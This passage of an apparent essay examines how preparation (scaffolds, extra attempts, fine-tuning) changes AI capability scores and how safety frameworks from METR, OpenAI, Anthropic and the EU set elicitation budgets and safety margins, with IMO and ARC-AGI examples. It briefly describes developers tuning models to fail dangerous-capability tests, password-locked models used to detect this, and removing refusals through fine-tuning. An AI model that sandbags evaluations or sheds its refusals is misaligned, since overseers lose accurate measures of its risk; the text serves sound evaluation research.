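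The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The scale sets GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. The median lag is about 1.3 times that difference.

Gringras and Salahshoor calculate a paper's lag by subtracting the index score of the best model in the paper from that of the best model available on the test date. If a paper tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Claude Opus 4.5 is the best model, the lag is 7.9 points, even if the researchers spend a year building a scaffold for Sonnet. The 10.45 points therefore measure only the effect of the researchers' choice of model, and any shortfall from weak preparation would be additional.

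Researchers can end up testing a weaker model than the best available, either by using an old model or by using a cheaper one when a better version is already out. The audit found 4,014 papers that used the cheaper version, and the median difference between the two versions was 12.63 points. However, that median depends on the release date used for GPT-4, because most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. The audit counts only versions released within 90 days of each other, and by its dates these two came out exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, they fall just outside the limit, and the median drops to 8.54 points.

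The overall lag is also uncertain, because only 18% of the full texts give a test date. For the rest, the audit assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median lag was only 3.52 points, though these papers may not be typical, since medical papers were much more likely to give a date than coding papers. Assuming a delay of a full year instead of 180 days reduces the overall median to 3.83. The typical paper did test a model behind the best one, but the size of the gap depends largely on the assumed delay.

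The audit mainly shows which details of preparation researchers leave out. Only 21% of the full texts reporting tests of a model with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the full texts reporting tests of a model capable of using tools stated whether it had any. Researchers may have given a model tools without reporting it, so these figures cannot show by how many points weak preparation lowered scores.

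Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate how far a score could fall, with nine successive downgrades reducing it from 80.8% to about 10%. Only three of the steps use direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model, so the example is a poor estimate of the effect of preparation alone.

### What determines the size of the gap

The gap depends first on how much preparation the developer has already done. GPT-4 gained far more from OpenAI's post-training than from METR's later work. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's own scaffolds did no better with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 than METR's standard scaffolds, one of which was the simple ReAct loop.

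Preparation also helps more when a model fails for reasons that are easy to fix. Qian and colleagues found that nearly all the scaffolds forced answers into the right format, so a model doesn't lose points for correct answers in the wrong form. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The 54-point difference reflects how well engineers had connected the scaffold to the benchmark, but a reader who saw only the lower score might mistake it for a limit of the model.

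The effect of preparation also depends on the kind of task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested the same small change to an agent's instructions in three settings. Average scores rose in all four comparisons on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and in seven of eight on a maze benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly. This may be because developers already train their models heavily on command-line work.

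Finally, a scaffold can raise the score by using more computation each time the model answers, known as test-time computing. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker always recognizes a correct solution. With $n$ attempts, the chance of success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If attempts were independent and a checker always recognized a correct answer, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would solve the problem 83% of the time with five attempts. Real gains are smaller, because a model often repeats the same mistake and checkers are imperfect. One method that Davidson and colleagues examined generates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and has a second model choose the best. This improves performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer takes about 200 times as much compute to generate.

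More computation doesn't guarantee a better score, though. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the amount of text the model processed per solved task varied by up to 40 times between scaffolds, but success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes a scaffold that took in 65 times as much text as another but scored lower, 52.1% against 57.8%.

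The OECD's rule limits the cost of building a system but not the cost of each answer, so an expert could imagine a system that is cheap to build but uses so much test-time computing that it is far too expensive to run.

### Whether newer models gain less

If developers build more preparation into each new model, scaffolds should matter less over time. The evidence from late 2026 supports this in part.

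The clearest support comes from coding, where *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared complex scaffolds with a very simple one on SWE-bench Verified. The gains from the complex scaffolds started at roughly 10 to 14 points and generally shrank as the models got stronger, though DeepSeek's models didn't follow this pattern on a harder version of the benchmark. The likely explanation is that a model must be capable enough to use a complex scaffold, but strong models don't need one. In that case, moderately capable models gain the most, so a better model can gain more than a worse one.

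Epoch AI earlier concluded that performance on SWE-bench Verified depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities. In recent comparisons, the model matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the average effect of each model and each scaffold across many benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst was 45 points for models and 9 points for scaffolds.

This five-to-one ratio depends on what the researchers included, since adding one very weak model would increase it. Averaging across benchmarks can also hide large effects. A scaffold that raises the score by 15 points on one benchmark and lowers it by 15 on another has an average effect of zero, although choosing the right scaffold for each would help a great deal.

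*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks. It therefore solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other, and 38 of the 39 in at least one. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a model's results can also vary between runs in the same scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* points out that many comparisons don't include repeat runs to check for this. It compared scaffolds across seven models and found that no scaffold was consistently the best.

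Results for individual new models are mixed:

- In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), an automatically improved scaffold raised the score of Kimi K3 by about 5 points on new tasks. It also cut the average number of steps from 23 to 10. The result has no estimate of random variation.
- *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models follow banking rules. The choice of scaffold made a significant difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but not for its successor, V4.1-Flash. With 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that models respond differently was only suggestive.
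- GPT-5.6 Sol still benefited from scaffolding in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, at a higher cost in computing.

Together with Starace's results for Opus, these findings suggest that preparation raises newer models' scores less on familiar tasks, especially coding, but can still raise them a lot on harder or less familiar ones. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a strong model's first score is close to its best.

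Most of these comparisons also replace one existing scaffold with another. All of these systems belong to $F(t, 0, 0)$, the set available with no further preparation, so the experiments mainly show which existing system is best. Even if every public scaffold gave the same score, a team with a year and USD 1 million might do much better by fine-tuning the model, writing new tools and building a scaffold specifically for the test.

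## Whose preparation counts when assessing danger

The OECD's experts imagined a team spending a year on a test that nobody had a reason to prepare for. Some people may well have a reason to prepare when the goal is to use AI to help make a weapon or break into a power company's network, and they can keep working on a model after its developer has finished testing it. Safety assessors therefore usually count preparation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven developers whose policies cover capability elicitation, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Assessors still have to decide whose preparation to assume, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group would get very different results from the same model.

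### Why a missed capability costs more

METR's guidelines for elicitation give three reasons for testing more than the model as released. People may fine-tune the model, for example after its developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Even if nobody can change the weights, many users will try many prompts and tools, and testers will struggle to predict how well the best of these will work. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with if testers try to improve the model's performance.

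The argument for counting preparation in safety tests is roughly as follows:

1. People can improve a model after its developer has tested it, through better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and through fine-tuning if they can change its weights.
2. Some people who want to misuse a model would do this work.
3. Missing a dangerous capability can lead to deaths, while overstating one mostly leads to delays and unnecessary safeguards.
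4. Assessors should therefore rate the model as such people could prepare it, and lean toward the higher rating when they are unsure.

A simple calculation shows how much the third premise matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous once someone has prepared it. Let $L$ be the net loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and $K$ the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worthwhile if

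$$pL > (1-p)K, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{K}{K+L}$$

If $L$ is 99 times as large as $K$, the developer should add safeguards as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but it is probably high for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

Overstating a capability still has a downside. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm could therefore hold up a useful model, including one that would help defenders find security flaws.

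### Matching the budget to an actor

Almost any model looks dangerous if the assessor allows unlimited preparation. Suppose the assessor rates a model by the highest score a team could reach on a set of dangerous tasks, using systems built around that model. With enough money and time, the team could keep training the model until little of the original was left. The score would then depend on what known techniques can do and hardly at all on the original model. Every model would score about the same, so a developer couldn't use the scores to decide which ones need safeguards.

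Assessors usually respond by limiting the budget to what a particular kind of attacker would have. If actor $a$ has money $B_a$ and time $H_a$, the assessor estimates $R_m(t, B_a, H_a, S)$. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two such actors in its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For known types of weapon, the actor is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new types, it is a "well-resourced team", which a footnote describes as having, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programs. The money has to cover the whole weapons project, so only part of it would go to preparing the model. The footnote does not specify how long the team has.

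Both companies also compare the actor with someone who lacks the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without such a baseline, an assessor might blame the model for something that a rich group could have done anyway by hiring specialists.

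Which actor to assume is a judgment call, and a developer that wants a low rating could choose a weak one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends stating the tools, skills and resources an attack would require, and how capable the attackers are, from novices to organized hacking groups. This allows outsiders to object to a bad choice, though it doesn't prevent one. The right budget can also change over time. Strong models can now write scaffolds for weaker ones, as described above, so a novice may no longer need to know how to build one.

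Once assessors have chosen an actor, they need testers who can do at least as well. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that this depends on how the two groups compare in labor and skill. A test team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and more skill per person. The team can also read the same new research on fine-tuning and scaffolds as the terrorists.

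Real test teams may have much less time than the people they stand in for. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires testers to match the elicitation capabilities of the relevant misuse actors. It says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Five testers working for 20 days put in 100 person-days, compared with 500 for four attackers working for six months, or about 125 business days. Redwood's 100 contractors would reach 2,000 person-days in the same 20 days, but they would have only a month to learn from their mistakes.

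Outside testers sometimes get even less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that more time and access would reduce errors in both directions, because testers could find hidden capabilities and rerun tests that had made a model look more dangerous than it was.

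### How METR's procedure works

METR's guidelines are meant to estimate what a moderate amount of elicitation could achieve, without requiring testers to do all of it. The testers begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over several steps. They also give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and keep track of long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best.

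The testers then run the model on a set of practice tasks, look for the most important causes of failure and try to fix them. They repeat this until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. Finally, they run the model on tasks held out from practice and sort the remaining failures into three categories.

| Failure | Can testers fix it? | Examples from METR | Treatment on held-out tasks |
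|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Yes, with a small fix that works for nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Yes for one kind of task, but the fix may cause problems elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its text allowance | The testers choose between two options |

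Refusals count as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning can probably remove them. The test is supposed to measure what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it, not what the model is inclined to do.

METR's "real" category includes both failures that require new research and cases in which a better scaffold would help but would take a lot of work to build. A team with a year might well build that scaffold, so an expert following the OECD's rule could count some of these failures as successes. METR's categories therefore depend on an assumed budget too, although the guidelines do not give it in money or months.

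The guidelines also include measures to stop a developer from using the procedure to get a low score. An outside reviewer can read the records of failed attempts to check that each failure is in the right category. Testers may exclude or repeat attempts affected by spurious failures, but if the score drops significantly as a result, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Another check uses a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless it is given a password. If the procedure works, it should produce the same score with and without the password.

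Some of METR's rules prevent scores from being too high. If the model does much better on practice tasks than on held-out ones, the testers may have overfitted their fixes. If the model seems to have memorized a solution, the testers must collect specific evidence of this before excluding the task, because a high score alone could mean that the model is good at it.

When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with this method or shown experimentally that the three types of failure behave as it expected. It calls the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

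### Tradeoffs and new domains

Tradeoffs are cases where someone adapts a known method to a new domain. METR's example is a browsing tool that can't read certain websites without extra code for each one. Any competent programmer could write the code for a particular site, but nobody can write it in advance for every site. The OECD's experts faced the same problem with the bar charts, since a system trained to read them would not have worked for the whole test.

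METR lets testers treat tradeoffs in either of two ways:

- They can treat them like spurious failures and fix them, or count them as successes, on the held-out tasks.
- They can fix them on the practice tasks and count any that remain on the held-out tasks as real failures.

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 held-out tasks after the testers have fixed all spurious failures. It fails another 30 because of tradeoffs, and the remaining 20 are real failures. If the testers count every tradeoff as a success, the score is 80%. If they instead improve the scaffold on the practice tasks, and the model then solves 12 of the 30, the score is 62%. The model and the test are the same, so the 18-point difference comes entirely from how the testers handle tradeoffs.

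The guidelines leave this choice to the testers, who can decide based on the threat they are assessing. An attacker who wants to break into one type of computer system needs a fix only for that system and would probably make it, so counting the tradeoff as a success is more realistic. If the concern is what an agent could do by itself across many unfamiliar tasks, nobody may be there to adapt it each time, so the lower score may be the better estimate. Testers who report only one of the two figures should say which option they used.

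### Adding a safety margin

Testers can never be sure that they have found the best way to use a model. OpenAI's framework therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. To allow for this, an assessor can add a safety margin to the score. If $\hat{R}_m$ is the measured score, $\mu$ the margin and $T$ the score at which the model counts as dangerous, the assessor treats the model as below the threshold only if

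$$\hat{R}_m + \mu < T$$

The margin is large enough if it covers the elicitation gap the testers have left, that is, if $\mu \geq R_m - \hat{R}_m$, where $R_m$ is the best score the chosen actor could reach. Measured gaps vary so widely between models and tests that no single margin would suit them all.

METR asks testers to declare that they believe their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works. METR suggests checking these declarations later, either by having another team try to improve the score significantly or by comparing the projection with what the model has achieved by then.

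For example, suppose the threshold is 60%, the measured score is 45% and the margin is 10 points. The model passes because the total, 55%, is below the threshold. If a second team with the actor's budget then reaches 57%, the gap was at least 12 points, so the margin was too small. The original decision was still right, since 57% is below the threshold, but the testers should use a larger margin next time. If the second team reaches only 50%, that result suggests the margin was sufficient, but it is weaker evidence because both teams may have missed the same improvement.

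The EU Code also requires a margin. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, the margin must account for insufficient elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. The text also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which METR's two checks would measure. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

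OpenAI applies a margin but doesn't quantify it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Similarly, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. Its disadvantage is that readers can't tell from the announcement how close Astra was to the threshold, or how much of the concern came from test results rather than uncertainty about them.

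### What official and company rules assume

AISI's protocol and Google DeepMind's framework also base their assessments on particular actors. AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their skill with elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject and computing power. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* considers people who misuse the company's deployed or stolen models. Google DeepMind updated the framework in April 2026.

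| Rules | Whose resources? | Is fine-tuning included? | How far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Users, thieves and the developer's own staff | Yes, at least basic fine-tuning | Moderate further elicitation, with no fixed period |
| European Commission | Misuse actors in the developer's risk scenarios, and expected users | Yes, as an example of a suitable method | A margin for later improvements, with no fixed period |
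| AISI | Malicious actors with different skills, knowledge and computing power | Not in its list of techniques | No fixed period, but AISI sees elicitation as a possible forecasting tool |
| OpenAI | The high end of what attackers are likely to achieve | Yes, if the company will release the weights | Best scaffolds available now, with new tests as methods improve |
| Anthropic | People with basic training, or a team with millions of dollars | Recommends protection against misuse of modified or stolen weights | For automated AI research, counts progress that the company expects |
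| Google DeepMind | People misusing deployed or stolen models | Stolen models count, and a thief could fine-tune them | Tracks some risks before they become critical |

Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code requires developers to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", which the Code's glossary places beyond best practice. The appendix lists fine-tuning as a possible method, along with prompts, scaffolds, tools and more test-time computing, but does not require it in every test. If the relevant misuse actor could fine-tune the model, though, a developer would find it hard to match that actor's capabilities without fine-tuning it too.

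The appendix also requires testers to set up the model as people are expected to use it, for example with the same tools as a planned product. This covers accidents and ordinary use, which a test based only on attackers could miss.

The Code's other forward-looking requirements mostly concern the developer's plans. At least once a year, developers must check whether their safety procedures are suitable for how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. They must also estimate when one of their future models will reach the next level of risk. Neither requirement specifies how many months an attacker may spend preparing the current model.

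The same is true of the other rules in the table. The OECD's rule specified a budget and a time limit for its experts, although the team was imaginary. The safety rules describe more realistic actors but set no deadline for their work. Two companies could therefore follow the same rule, assume the same kind of attacker and still test for different amounts of preparation.

AISI's list may leave out fine-tuning because its protocol focuses on what people can do with prompts, tools and scaffolds. That suits a model people can only use online, but for a downloadable model, the list would miss one of the main things an attacker could do.

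### What developers report

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about their models with the Code's requirements. For Appendix 3.2, it found relevant information for three models:

- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported tools, scaffolds and repeated improvements to prompts. In tests related to weapons, it also used "helpful-only" versions, which a developer trains to comply with requests that the normal model would refuse.
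- For GPT-5, OpenAI reported tools in its cybersecurity tests. It also reported scaffolds, prompts and special post-training, but did not specify which of these three it had used in which tests.
- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported tools, scaffolds, prompts and many parallel attempts.

The other five models, from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are each marked "Not Mentioned". These developers may have done some elicitation without reporting it. Meta's safety policy, for example, has a provision on elicitation, but the comparison includes no report of elicitation for Llama 4.

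Even the three developers with relevant reports allowed different amounts of test-time computing. Anthropic gave results for five attempts at some virology questions, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at some cybersecurity tasks, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a model that solves a task 10% of the time in one attempt would solve it 41% of the time with five attempts, 72% with 12 and more than 99% with 50. Real differences would be smaller, for the reasons given with the formula, but a reader who saw only the final scores could easily mistake the effect of more attempts for a sign of a more dangerous model.

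The rules have become stricter since then, at least on paper. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying law was due to start on August 2, 2026. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not listed. They still have to obey the law where it applies to them, but they can show compliance in another way.

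The companies' policies have also changed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, says that the company now responds to some risks when they become significant, before they reach a critical level. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that the company acted on uncertainty before release. However, readers can't learn from either example how much time and money the testers spent on elicitation, which they would need to know to judge whether the testers had matched a particular attacker.

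### Online and downloadable models

If people can use a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can test it again when better scaffolds or prompts appear, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if the new score is too high. The safety margin therefore has to last only until the next test. Redwood Research recommends this approach, which treats a changing situation as a series of short, stable periods, with a new evaluation for each.

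Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Anyone with a copy can wait for better techniques and then apply them. As explained earlier, $R_m(t, B, H, S)$ cannot fall as $t$ increases, so the margin would have to be large enough for every future date:

$$\hat{R}_m + \mu \geq R_m(t', B_a, H_a, S) \quad \text{for all } t' \geq t$$

The same budget may also buy more computing power in later years. No test team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on the model. Redwood Research makes this point about "the entirety of the ML research community", which would have to include future researchers.

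Before releasing a downloadable model, developers can run a worst-case fine-tuning study, in which their own specialists try to make the model as dangerous as they can under secure conditions. This is a much better guide to the model's potential danger than testing with prompts alone. However, it shows only what one team achieved with the techniques of the time, so the result is still a lower bound on how dangerous the model could become.

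The difference between online and downloadable models is not absolute. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, so customers can do some of what they could do with the weights. OpenAI's framework lists both enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as changes that can require a new assessment. Anyone who steals an online model's weights also has the same access as if the model were downloadable, so the plan to retest it later works only if the weights stay secure.

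The risk added by a downloadable model can also shrink over time. Five years after its release, attackers may be able to prepare it much better, but they may also have newer models that are more dangerous without any preparation. The old model would then add little to what they could do anyway. This argument depends on other developers releasing dangerous models, so it is a poor reason for the first developer to publish one.

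The November 2025 comparison found no information from developers on elicitation for five models. Three of these, Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, can be downloaded, so other people can keep preparing them indefinitely.

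## One general system or one built for the test

An attacker can use a model prepared to break into one power company's network even if the preparation makes it useless for everything else. A ministry deciding what schools should teach needs to know what AI could do across a whole job. The same preparation can therefore count fully in an assessment of the attack risk and hardly at all in the ministry's assessment.

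### Three standards of scope

Assessors can set the scope at three widths:

- Under a question-type standard, each kind of question can have its own system. A program that reads only bar charts gets credit for the bar-chart questions.
- Under a whole-test standard, one system must take every question on the test, as well as new questions of the same kinds. It may be useless for anything else.
- Under a whole-ability standard, the system must also handle other tasks that use the ability the test samples, such as the arithmetic that adults need at home and at work.

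Let $S_Q$, $S_T$ and $S_A$ be the scopes for the question type, the test and the ability. Each includes the one before it, so by the earlier argument about widening the scope,

$$R(t, B, H, S_A) \le R(t, B, H, S_T) \le R(t, B, H, S_Q)$$

for any fixed set of questions of that type. The OECD's experts split over item 20 because some applied the question-type standard and others one of the wider ones.

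### How a score can rise without the ability

The OECD's numeracy test includes a question about how many bottles are in a picture. The answer is useful only as evidence that the person can do thousands of similar tasks. This works well for people, because an adult who can answer the question can usually do the other tasks too. But engineers can prepare an AI system for the test questions alone, and then its correct answers are not good evidence that it can do the rest.

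The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, describes two kinds of overfitting in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In task-specific overfitting, the builder knows the actual tasks. To show how far this can go, the foundation published a scaffold that scores 100% on all of its public games by replaying human players' moves. In domain-specific overfitting, the builder prepares for one kind of task, for example by training a model on many artificial lookalikes. The model then does better on new tasks of that kind, but not on other kinds.

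Testers can detect the first problem with held-out tasks and the second by testing the same ability in a different format. Suppose a model scores 40% on everything before preparation.

| What the preparation taught | Practice tasks | New tasks, same format | Same ability, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the practice tasks | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Tricks that suit this kind of test | 90% | 85% | 42% |
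| The ability itself | 85% | 82% | 80% |

A tester who looked only at the practice tasks would rank the three systems in the wrong order.

Held-out tasks help less if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore gave the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games mostly different mechanics from the public games. It reported that one entrant in its 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on the hidden ones.

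Changing the format can also mislead in the other direction, because the new format may add its own difficulties. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, both made up of still puzzles, but at 7.8% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The games also require exploration, which the puzzles don't, and part of the drop came from the software that ran the test, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the models' skill was limited to still puzzles.

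*Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities* describes a more controlled test in which researchers gave OpenAI's o3 puzzles as text or as images, with and without programming tools. They also checked whether the rule o3 gave for each puzzle was correct. A correct answer based on the wrong rule would suggest that o3 had used a trick that might fail on the next puzzle.

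### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried the problems with two specialized systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for the rest. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

People first translated the problems by hand into formal languages, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, whereas contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours.

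This was a success under the question-type standard in algebra, number theory and geometry, but a failure in combinatorics, the subject of the two unsolved problems. It falls short of the whole-test standard because neither system could have taken the exam paper as the students received it. The translation is also hard to count as preparation, because a preparation budget covers building a system once, and here a person had to translate each new problem.

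In 2025, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini read the International Mathematical Olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general-purpose model.

These results meet the whole-test standard, but Google DeepMind had prepared its model for the contest. It trained Gemini on additional theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. The score alone therefore doesn't show how much of the skill extends beyond contest problems.

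Better evidence on that point comes from research mathematics, where there are no past exams to practice on. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A different model took the Olympiad, but this result suggests that general models' mathematical ability now extends well beyond contests.

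Specialized systems do not always come first, but in this case they were about a year ahead of general models. A government that dismissed the 2024 result as too narrow would have missed a useful warning.

### o3 and the ARC puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In the foundation's 2024 competition, the best result on the hidden puzzles was 53.5%, which came from systems built for the benchmark.

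In December 2024, OpenAI's general model o3 did much better. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a preview version solved 75.7% of 100 hidden puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. ARC Prize later estimated the cost at about USD 26 per puzzle for the lower score and USD 4,560 for the higher one. People had solved such puzzles for about USD 5 each.

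OpenAI had trained the preview version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, argued that this was the wrong experiment and that nobody could directly compare the result with human scores. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, though not human-level general intelligence. Defenders of the result pointed out that the public training set exists for this purpose and made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data.

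The 100 test puzzles were not public, so memorized answers cannot easily explain the result. But the training may have taught o3 the format and the kinds of rules ARC puzzles tend to use, and even a tiny fraction of the data might be enough for that. The result is therefore good evidence under the whole-test standard. Marcus's objection applies to the whole-ability standard, where it matters whether o3 would have done as well on kinds of puzzles it had never practiced.

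The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 doesn't show how much training on ARC puzzles affected the earlier version's score. OpenAI said it had not trained the released version directly on the puzzles, and The Decoder reported scores of 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. But the released version was also smaller, handled images as well as text, and used less computation per answer, and any of these differences could have lowered its score. To isolate the effect of the practice puzzles, OpenAI would have had to train two otherwise identical models, one with the puzzles and one without, and test both with the same amount of computation.

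That experiment has become harder to do because ARC puzzles are now widespread online. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colors, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material. A general model can therefore be prepared for a well-known test, whether or not its developer intended this.

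### What ARC Prize allows

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation tried to exclude such preparation. The benchmark consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions or a stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$\left[\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

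An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and the AI's total for each game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completes.

At launch, the official leaderboard did not allow scaffolds made for the games, and the models had no tools. Every leading model scored below 1%. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into a scaffold. It also wanted to treat AI like its human testers, who had no practice or advice beforehand.

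The foundation supported the rule with an experiment. Researchers built scaffolds using three of the public games, and the foundation tested the scaffolds on the full public set. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. Neither game was among the three used to build the scaffolds, so the results suggest that the gains carry over to some new games and not to others. The foundation, however, concluded that gains on games the builders had seen don't carry over to unseen ones.

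#### The objection from product settings

OpenAI objected to the test conditions in July 2026. The official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and argued that tests should match real use.

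According to The Decoder, ARC Prize initially replied that standardized settings without company-specific features kept the comparison fair. In September it began publishing two results. One comes from its Standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The other comes from its Provider Adapter, which uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and managing long conversations.

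The table shows the best scores on the hidden games. The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting, "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness. The harness can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness at 81.2%, but its best listed score, 97.7%, is below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

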